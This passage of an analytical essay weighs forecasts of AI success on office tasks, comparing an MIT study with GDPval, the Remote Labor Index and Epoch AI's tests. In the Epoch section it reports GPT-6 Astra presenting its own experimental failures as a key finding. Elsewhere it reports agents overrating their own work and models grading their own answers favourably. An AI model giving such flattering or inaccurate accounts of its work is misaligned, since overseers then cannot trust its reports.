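The success rate on the median task is 5.2 percentage points higher in July's forecast for 2030 than in April's forecast for 2029. The later date accounts for 3.4 points of the difference, and the new estimates account for 1.8. The new estimates are also well within April's range for January 2030, which was 88% to 94%.

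The doubling time changed much more, from 3.8 months to 2.7, but about 70% of that change comes from the flatter slope rather than faster AI progress. Combining July's slope with April's yearly gain gives a doubling time of 3.0 months.

The slope changed by 0.08 between April and July, more than chance would normally explain. If April's ratings were the first part of a larger random sample, a typical change would have been about 0.03. The likely reason for the larger change is that ratings from before February 2026, when the order of the answers became random, differ from later ones. Across all models, the slope is −0.361 in the early ratings and −0.243 in the later ones. The early ratings made up three-quarters of April's data but only a fifth of July's, a shift large enough to account for the whole change in the slope across all models.

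It isn't clear why the two sets of ratings differ. The order of the answers may have mattered more for long tasks, or the survey may have reached different occupations later on. Mertens and colleagues correct the early ratings for the position of each answer, but they apply the same correction to ten-minute and week-long tasks, so the correction could hardly remove a difference in slope.

The revision is reassuring about the measurements, because it uses three and a half times as many ratings as the earlier version and its 2030 figure for the median task differs by less than two points. It isn't evidence that the trend will continue, because both versions cover the same 41 models.

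### Curves that fit the same data

Mertens and colleagues warn that other equations could give materially different dates for reaching high success rates. They tried one alternative, known as the complementary log-log curve:

success rate = 1 − e^(−e^*x*)

Here *x* rises steadily with the release date, as the log-odds do in the main forecast. The two curves are similar in the middle of the range, but near the top, the failure rate falls much faster on this one.

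The researchers describe the results as quantitatively similar, which is fair in percentage points. A complementary log-log curve through the fitted success rates for the median task in April 2024 (57%) and July 2025 (69%) reaches about 98% in January 2030, compared with 93% in the main forecast. But an office that has to correct the failures would have about seven per hundred answers to fix under the main forecast and only about two under the alternative curve.

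Both curves also assume that success rates will eventually approach 100%, which they can't do if raters wrongly reject some good answers. Suppose that raters accept only 85% of even excellent answers. The equation then becomes

success rate = 0.85 × *s*

where *s* is the share of answers that are excellent, and the log-odds of *s* rise in a straight line. To pass through the same two success rates, *s* has to gain 0.59 in log-odds a year instead of 0.41.

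The table compares this ceiling with the fitted trend and with a slowdown that halves the yearly gain after July 2025. The ceiling and the slowdown are hypothetical, included to show how sensitive the forecast is. All figures are for the median task.

| Case | July 2025 | December 2026 | January 2028 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend | 69% | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| Half the yearly gain | 69% | 75% | 79% | 85% |
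| 85% ceiling | 69% | 77% | 81% | 84% |

Halving the yearly gain or adding the ceiling lowers the 2030 figure by eight or nine points and more than doubles the number of failures. With half the gain, the 2030 figure would be 77% for the longest tasks in the data and 90% for the shortest.

If the yearly gain halved, the success rate on the median task would still reach 93%, but not until 2034, more than four years later than forecast. Under the ceiling, it would never reach 93%, even though 98% of the models' answers would be excellent by January 2030. Most of the measured failures would then be good answers that raters rejected. Raters would also reject some good work by competent people, so a human baseline would help to locate any such ceiling.

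The existing data can't show which curve is right. The fitted trend, the complementary log-log curve and the curve with an 85% ceiling stay within half a percentage point of each other between April 2024 and July 2025, but they give 93%, 98% and 84% respectively for January 2030. That 14-point spread is a better guide to the uncertainty than the two-point confidence band.

About 3,000 new ratings, spread over several models released in December 2026, would reduce the sampling error to about one and a half percentage points. That would probably be enough to distinguish the fitted trend from the slowdown, but distinguishing the trend from the ceiling might take until 2028.

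### Reasons to expect slower progress

The simplest reason the 2030 figure could be wrong is cost. Training a language model takes a huge number of calculations, known as its training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued from mid-2025 to January 2030, training would take about 570 times as much compute.

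Better chips would provide only part of this increase. Gundlach and colleagues put Moore's law, the long-running trend of improving computer chips, at a 32-fold gain in hardware efficiency over ten years, or about fivefold over four and a half. Training would still cost about 120 times as much, so the successor to a model that cost $100 million to train in 2025 would cost $12 billion. The largest companies might be able to afford that, but costs can't keep rising this fast for long. Mertens and colleagues add that physical limits may slow the improvement of chips.

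Developers could in principle make up for slower growth in compute with better algorithms, meaning better model designs and training methods. By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, so a model could reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

The researchers first removed innovations, such as a newer way of encoding word positions, from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested this way gave less than a tenfold gain. They then compared two designs at different scales. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of current language models, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an older design it replaced. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach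 a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

The Transformer's efficiency advantage grows with scale, and extrapolating it to the compute used in 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, whose benefit also depends on scale, contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, the two account for 88% of the efficiency gain that the researchers could reconstruct, measured in logarithmic terms.

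If this pattern holds, slower growth in compute would also reduce the benefit from algorithms. The effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that the yearly gain in log-odds is proportional to the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.1-fold a year. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year and algorithms kept their pace, models would keep about two-thirds of their yearly gain. If 88% of the algorithmic progress slowed along with compute, they would keep only about half, which is the slowdown shown in the table, with a success rate of 85% in 2030.

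Mertens and colleagues cite this work, which shares an author (Neil Thompson) with their own, as a sign that algorithmic progress may be slowing. Gundlach and colleagues found that past progress depended on scale and inferred that limits on compute could slow future progress, but they did not measure a slowdown. Their largest experimental model had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, so the factor of 350 is a long extrapolation. They also considered only innovations up to 2023.

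The 2023 cut-off matters because the MIT trend covers the years right after it, when developers introduced reasoning models. These language models are trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, although reasoning models cost more to run.

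Part of the yearly gain of 0.41 in the MIT trend could also come from the switch to reasoning models, which can happen only once. None of the frontier models on the study's lists for 2024 was a reasoning model, while the lists for 2025 include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-5 with its thinking mode turned on. The researchers could check this with data they already have by comparing GPT-5 with and without the thinking mode, or DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released shortly before it. Each model has about 1,500 ratings, enough to detect a difference of three or four percentage points.

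Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make a similar argument about METR's time horizons. They treat overall ability as the ability a model has without reasoning multiplied by the ability that reasoning adds. Each follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. They prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the last, can look exponential until the final one starts to level off. On this view, a smooth trend continues only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

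The simpler of two forecasts made in February 2026 fits a single S-curve to the time horizons and puts the fastest growth on 6 June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth. The best horizon at that time was just under two hours, so the curve implied a limit of roughly four hours. METR's later measurements have ruled this out, since the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

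The other forecast uses separate curves for basic ability and reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November update found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with no sign of flattening. Four months is a short test, and some of METR's recent figures are rough, but progress on software tasks has so far contradicted this forecast too.

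Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous one of their own. Their fit also had a weakness, because they minimised the error in the horizon itself instead of its logarithm. As a result, the few most recent models, which had by far the longest horizons, largely determined the curve. But the failure of their forecasts doesn't refute the general point that a trend can depend on a series of separate breakthroughs, and 15 months of data can't show whether the next one will come in time.

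### Reasons to expect faster progress

Mertens and colleagues describe the projection as both a "continued trend" and an upper bound, and the first description is better. The projection is an upper bound only if progress can't speed up and the measured pace isn't too low.

The measured pace may well be a little too low because some raters weren't paying full attention. The researchers allowed raters to fail one of the four attention checks, and about 41% of the ratings come from raters who did. Across all 41 models, the yearly gain is 0.414 in ratings from those who passed every check and 0.336 in ratings from those who failed one, a difference too large to be chance.

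This would be expected if careless raters find it harder to tell a good answer from a bad one, because their scores would then differ less between old and new models. If the frontier trend were steeper by the same proportion among careful raters, the median task would reach 94% in January 2030 instead of 93%. This correction is small, and it doesn't account for errors that careful raters miss.

The software around the models could have a larger effect. The models in the MIT study had only a written prompt, whereas AI agents can use tools, look things up, run calculations and check their own work. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model solved about 33% with simple software that let it run commands and edit files, while the best public system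 built on the same model solved 62%.

That is a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, or about three years of the MIT trend. Office tasks that include all the information in the prompt probably offer less room for improvement, because the model has nothing to look up and no program to test. A calculator and a second look would have caught the error in the restaurant bill that charged full price for half a plate of calamari, but they wouldn't make a vague leadership programme more convincing. METR's finding that models do worse on work that calls for judgement is consistent with this.

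Falling costs could help in a similar way. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. If running models also becomes cheaper, a firm could afford to attempt each task several times and use another model to choose between the results. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, two independent attempts would produce at least one good answer 96% of the time.

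A model's repeated attempts at a task aren't independent. When METR reran tasks, the second try usually had the same result as the first. Extra attempts also help only if a firm can recognise the good answer, which is hardest for the long, open-ended tasks where models most need the help.

The most powerful cause of faster progress would be AI that does AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a surge in capabilities once AI automates this research. Mertens and colleagues cite it as an example of a more extreme projection than theirs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on one scale, also names automated research as a reason capabilities could outpace their past trend.

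The AI 2027 scenario's early predictions have been fairly accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, METR's time horizon at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as on one trajectory consistent with the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the trajectory the project first published, which contained an error. The project says a fair figure is somewhere between the two. This is good evidence that rapid progress in coding was foreseeable, but not that automated research will cause a surge, because the scenario places the surge later.

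*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why automated research might have less effect than one would expect. Economists often model AI capability as

*C* = *A* × *T*

where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. In this model a tenfold improvement in algorithms is as good as ten times the compute, so enough automated research could produce almost any gain. The paper also considers an extreme alternative, where better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to make use of them. A leap in algorithms would then have to wait for new data centres, however many AI researchers were at work.

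The paper says past algorithmic progress has been conclusively shown to have mostly benefited large-scale training. That is too strong if the evidence comes from experiments on models as small as those Gundlach and colleagues used. Reasoning is a possible counterexample, because developers can add it to an existing model with further training. There is also a near-term practical limit, because ordinary AI research includes designing tests, and METR found none of the models' test designs useful.

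Even a large acceleration would add only a few points to the 2030 figure. If the yearly gain had doubled after July 2025, the median task would reach 99% in January 2030, compared with 93% on the fitted trend. If the gain had halved, it would reach 85%. Doubling the gain would still change the failure rate by a larger factor than halving it. Failures would fall sixfold, from seven per hundred answers to about one, whereas halving the gain would slightly more than double them, to 15.

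### How well past extrapolations have done

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that extrapolating trends has worked reasonably well in areas close to AI, such as computer chips. It adds that how test scores relate to general ability is unclear.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published the closest parallel to the MIT forecast. They tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. One of these, the direct method, fits an S-curve to scores by release date, much as the MIT study does. They sorted 38 models by age into four groups, fitted each method to the older models and predicted the scores of the next group. For the best models of each period, the direct method had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points.

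Methods that used a model's release date to predict a general measure of ability, and then used that measure to predict its score on a particular test, had errors of 8–10 points. The MIT forecast has an advantage because an average over thousands of tasks should be steadier than the score on one benchmark. Still, an eight-point error would be several times as wide as the MIT study's confidence band, and the two-step methods predicted only as far as the next group of models.

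Pimpale and colleagues then forecast what the best AI agents would score in January 2026. Around the same time, 421 people answered similar questions in a survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | S-curve forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
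| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

(RE-Bench scores are not percentages. A score of 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts.)

The S-curve forecasts were six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the forecast put AI well below the human experts, but AI ended the year above them. That forecast assumed simple software around the model, and the researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from reasoning. The RE-Bench result also comes from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The survey was much more accurate on RE-Bench and about equally accurate on the two other benchmarks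 that both groups forecast.

Forecasts that rely more on judgement than on trends have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a large tournament that included questions about four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in predicting world events, had given the progress that took place an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This record is a reason for caution about forecasts that assume progress will slow down.

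These results don't transfer directly to office work. Developers work hard to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that some people's whole job is to raise the score on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody is known to do this for the MIT study's tasks. Benchmark scores also rise faster. Cybench scores went from 35% to 82% in about a year, while the MIT success rates rise by eight to ten points a year. A mistake about the pace of the MIT rates therefore has more time to grow before anyone can see it.

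On the log-odds scale, the S-curve forecast for Cybench was 0.85 too low after about one year, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was 0.46 too high. Shifting the MIT projection for the median task by 0.85 in either direction would give 86% or 97%. The MIT forecast covers more than four years, so its error could be larger.

Both groups were too optimistic about only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which was also the one where they predicted the highest score. Some survey participants reasoned that scores climb quickly along the steep part of an S-curve, and they expected this one to end the year near its practical maximum of about 90%, but it reached only 81%. Epoch AI is unsure why. Between 5% and 10% of the problems are probably flawed, which is too few to explain the whole shortfall, and the models Epoch AI had tested together solved 87% of the problems. The shortfall may have been chance,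 and one benchmark is weak evidence of a pattern. But the MIT forecast also extends success rates from the middle of an S-curve to near the top, where the study has no measurements of frontier models and where a few bad prompts or raters who are hard to satisfy can hold the score down.

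## What harder tests of real work show

The MIT forecast covers short written answers to prompts that contain all the necessary information. Three other tests give AI agents larger pieces of work, usually with files to read and software to use, and hold the results to a professional's standard. In OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matches or beats an experienced expert in about three-quarters of comparisons. The best model completes 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, and none has yet met the standard for an employee.

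### GDPval's comparison with experts

OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. The 44 chosen occupations include software developers, lawyers, nurses and film editors, and people in all 44 earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work they had done into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a branded PDF that explains how to handle reservations. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

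For *GDPval*, experts graded the models' work on 220 of these tasks. For each task, they saw the request and two unlabelled products, one from a model and one from the professional, and either picked the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's score comes from nearly 2,000 comparisons.

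The score is the share of wins plus ties. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reportedly scored 13.7%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 38.8%. Claude Opus 4.1, also from August 2025, scored highest in the original paper, at 47.6%. In updated *GDPval* results, the top model reached about 74%. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the log-odds of the score rose by about 1.1 a year, nearly three times the MIT study's 0.41.

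A score of 50% is slightly below parity, because ties count in the model's favour. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, a second, equally good professional would score 55% in the model's place. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone, which avoids this problem. A score of 74% would mean parity only if nearly half of all comparisons were ties, so the top model probably does better than the experts on these tasks.

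However, a model can beat an expert without producing usable work, because a grader who sees two flawed products still prefers one of them. A model can also lose to someone with 14 years' experience and still produce work that an employer would happily use. A score of 74% could therefore correspond to a higher or lower success rate by MIT's definition.

Two expert graders reached the same verdict only 71% of the time. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

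Models most often lost because they did not fully follow instructions, for example by leaving out a file promised in their response. GPT-5 also lost on formatting, with stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs and egregious errors in 86% of its slide decks. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its work, including by looking at images of the pages, the black squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with egregious errors fell to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. None of these faults could occur in the MIT study, where a model only writes text.

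Like the MIT study, GDPval includes the full context in its requests. It excludes tasks that require talking to other people, using proprietary software or drawing on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The models did worse in an experiment where the requests gave less context. The 74% is therefore good evidence about well-specified office work, but little evidence about work where somebody first has to find out what the client wants.

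### Why an Elo rating is not a success rate

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs GDPval's tasks on new models without including the professionals' work. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models can use a command line and browse the web, and each blind comparison is between the products of two models. The results become Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If model A has rating *R*ᴀ and model B has rating *R*ʙ, then

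chance that A's work wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866, and the firm fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. The 266-point gap implies that Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. The gap could be the same whether both models did most tasks acceptably or hardly any.

Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions. Ratings from different versions of the test are not comparable. According to the newsletter article *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 1861 on version 2 of GDPval-AA. Its rating on version 2.1 is 1730, but this doesn't mean that the model got worse.

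A second test from the same firm, AA-Briefcase, shows how far ratings and task scores can diverge. Models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos, and each receives an Elo rating and a score for the share of a rubric (a list of requirements) it meets. In the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Opus 5.5 meets 61.2% of the rubric and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon meets 61.8%, yet Opus 5.5 is 189 Elo points ahead of Gemini, enough to win about three comparisons in four. Claude Fable 5.2 meets 66.1% of the rubric but has a slightly lower Elo rating than Opus 5.5.

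An Elo scale can show whether models work at a human level if it also includes human work. The Remote Labor Index has such a scale, with the professionals' work fixed at 1,000 points. GDPval-AA ranks the models of late 2026, but measuring how often they match an expert requires comparing their work with experts' work.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built mostly from work freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 people on the freelance platform Upwork, collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

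One project is to make a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus photorealistic images in two colours of gold. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to match a recorded voiceover. Other projects cover architecture, music, product design and data analysis. The researchers excluded physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

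Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and give it one of three scores. A 1 means a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work. A 2 means it is as good as the professional's and the client would accept it, and a 3 means it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3, by majority vote of three evaluators.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. That is well above GDPval's 71%, but agreement is easier to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. With an automation rate near 40%, random agreement would be only about 52%, so the agreement rate for the newest models would be much more informative.

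The table shows how quickly the automation rate has risen. The project counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Scale Labs, July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
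| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic, November 2026 |

The July figure was initially 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had tested Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. If the model had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The current figure of 15.8% is consistent with 38 successes in 240 projects, so the model apparently succeeded on three of those 22.

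Part of the rise since October 2025 comes from a better set-up. In July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when needed. The budget per project had risen from $30 at launch to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

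The researchers also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends them back until they pass or the money runs out. They found the critic especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. Running one of the 2025 models in the new set-up would show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

The automation rate does not measure savings. Half of the projects cost a client $200 or less, so an agent that spent its full $150 budget could cost nearly as much as the freelancer, and more on the cheapest projects.

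Between October 2025 and November 2026, the log-odds of the best automation rate rose by 3.3, about eight times the yearly gain in the MIT study. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, completed 17.9% of the projects, and Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% two months later. Anthropic ran the newer model below its highest effort setting, so extra effort doesn't explain the jump. If the rest of the set-up was similar, a single generation of models raised the number of projects completed acceptably by 56.

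That looks more like a crashing wave than a rising tide, though the all-or-nothing standard may partly explain it. A design that improves from poor to almost acceptable adds nothing to the automation rate until one more small improvement makes it count in full. If many projects were almost acceptable in September, a moderate gain in quality could have made them all count at once.

In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) cautions that the 41.3% is not a forecast of how many jobs will disappear. Hinchcliffe also warns against extrapolating the recent growth to 2030. The rate has doubled about every three months, but from 41.3% it can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100%.

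### Longer projects are no harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long each had taken the professional who did it. Each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The researchers therefore decided not to calculate time horizons like METR's, which assume that AI does worse on tasks that take people longer. Models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

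The gentle slope in the MIT data might exist because raters overlook mistakes in short answers to long tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators inspect the complete product and the agents have no word limit, and the success rate still doesn't fall. So a flat curve can also appear when the work is demanding and the judges are strict.

The evidence is limited because Fable 5 succeeded at only 38 projects. Suppose it completed 16% of the shorter projects. With the MIT slope for all models, it would complete about 13% of projects ten times as long, a difference too small to detect with so few successes. With METR's average slope, it would complete only 2.5%, a drop that should be visible. The results count against a slope as steep as METR's for this kind of work, but the successes are too few to show whether the curve is flat or follows the MIT slope. The long projects may also happen to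 involve work that AI does well, unlike the short ones.

### AI judges and human judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness on four older models until it passed about 3% of their work overall, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then used it to evaluate two newer models.

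| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But its scores put Opus 4.8 almost 16 percentage points ahead of the older models, while the human evaluators' scores put it five points ahead. A trend measured with this judge would have risen about three times as fast as the real one.

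A judge can miss a failure that isn't obvious, as one of GPT-5.5's projects shows. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry to notice the mismatch, and the researchers say that AI models are still weakest at using software in this way. A judge calibrated on older models, whose failures are easier to see, can be too lenient with newer ones.

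GDPval's automated grader has a smaller problem. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI's researchers recommend it only as a cheap approximation, and note that models often rate their own answers more favourably. The five-point gap on single comparisons is weak evidence of whether the average score is right, because that depends on whether the grader's mistakes mostly go in one direction.

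The MIT study used human raters, but they saw only text and had nothing to open or run, so weak but convincing answers from newer models could have misled them in a similar way.

### Partial credit on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether six models could take over 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and a rubric listed what Epoch would expect from a person.

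*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every product or sent it back for revision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested in November, including the two newer models in its title, met the standard for an employee.

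A model can meet most requirements and still fail because the remaining ones are often the most important. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The experiment may have met many requirements, such as producing data and a written report, but its conclusion was wrong. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

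Tasks with more requirements are also harder to complete in full. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reportedly includes a test of legal work in which Mythos 5 met 92% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 17% of the tasks. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all of them on about 17% of tasks with 21 criteria. Real criteria vary in difficulty and mistakes tend to cluster, so the actual number of criteria per task could be quite different.

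A perfect rubric score doesn't guarantee acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but dropped them because work could meet the listed requirements and still look unprofessional, especially in design. For example, a client may not think to specify that the prongs of a ring should look carefully made. Another test, run by Artificial Analysis, addresses this problem by adding a check for invented facts to its legal rubric. Work that meets every criterion but contains a serious fabrication gets no credit.

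For a firm, the value of a 65% score depends on how long the rest takes to fix. Correcting a few labels on a chart may take a minute, whereas a badly designed experiment has to be redone. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't put a model 65% of the way to automating the work, since it may have met mainly the easy requirements. They found models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

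The zero pass rate is partly due to how Epoch selected the tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks when models master them, the remaining set will always look unautomated. The set is also so small that one pass would noticeably change the result. The test covers only one research organisation, whose work is probably harder to automate than the average text-based task.

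### Why the results differ so much

The four standards differ in more than strictness. The table shows what each test counts as success.

| Test | Work | Standard for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | Written answers, median 2.75 hours | A worker considers the answer usable without edits | A little over 70%, summer 2025 |
| GDPval | Office products, average 7 hours | An expert likes it at least as much as a professional's work | About 74% |
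| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, median 11.5 hours | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the professional's work | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 11 tasks from its own staff | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No model, November 2026 |

GPT-5 took the first three tests, so its results can be compared across them. It scored 38.8% on GDPval and only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Scale Labs. For a frontier model from the same time, the MIT equation gives success rates of 67% on seven-hour tasks and 65% on 11.5-hour tasks. The differences between the three tests are too large for chance to explain.

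Task length explains very little of the difference. The MIT success rate is only about four points lower for an 11.5-hour task than for the median MIT task, and success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

The standard an answer must meet matters much more. The MIT ratings isolate its effect fairly well because they apply several thresholds to the same answers. Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient and 27% were superior, a difference of 1.4 in log-odds. Subtracting 1.4 from the log-odds for a seven-hour task lowers the success rate from 67% to about 33%, slightly below GPT-5's 38.8% on GDPval. A stricter standard could therefore explain the whole gap between the two tests. This is a rough check, because the work MIT raters call superior may not be the work GDPval experts would prefer.

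Different quality standards can't explain most of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because both compare the AI's work with a professional's. Evaluators may have been stricter in the Remote Labor Index, where the AI's work also had to be acceptable to a client. But the drop from 38.8% on GDPval to 1.7% is 3.6 in log-odds, more than twice the gap between minimally sufficient and superior work in the MIT study.

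Most of that drop probably comes from differences in the kind of product and the software needed to make it. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects include far more design, video, audio and 3D modelling, and a model that writes well can still fail at these. In the early results, 46% of failed projects had poor-quality work, sometimes at the level of a child's drawing, and 36% were incomplete. About 18% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and a project could fail for more than one reason.

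The early successes, however, were not limited to text. They included sound effects, logos and advertisements as well as reports and data retrieval. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating something new from a simple prompt but poor at complex editing or at following a precise brief with many steps. That weakness would also affect text work, for example when a lawyer has to change one clause of a contract without contradicting the others.

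Epoch's results also suggest that models would still fail some tasks if unusual media were removed. They failed at research plans and short articles as well as graphics. As with the freelance projects, the finished product is judged as a whole, and one serious flaw is enough for rejection. An Epoch employee's work also depends on knowing what colleagues want and what a good research project looks like, which a self-contained prompt can only partly describe.

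*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) starts from O\*NET, as the MIT study does, to try to avoid the differences between custom sets of tasks. The researchers created nearly 5,000 workplace scenarios in nine occupations and gave simulated software tools to an agent built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The agent averaged 4.1 out of 5 for following the right overall procedure but executed only about 60% of the required tool calls (instructions to other software) correctly.

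If office work follows a similar pattern, agents often know what to do but then enter the wrong date or update the wrong record. In the MIT study, a written answer would get credit for the plan without exposing such errors. The evidence is weak, though, because an AI model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the scenarios and simulated the software, and an AI judge scored the results.

When Somerstep and colleagues withheld some of the information and simulated a user who could supply it, the agent completed more of the procedure but made more mistakes in its tool calls. It often recovered only part of the missing information by asking questions. So talking with the user does not necessarily correct the kind of error that a supervisor would find hardest to spot.

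### What the tests imply for text-based tasks

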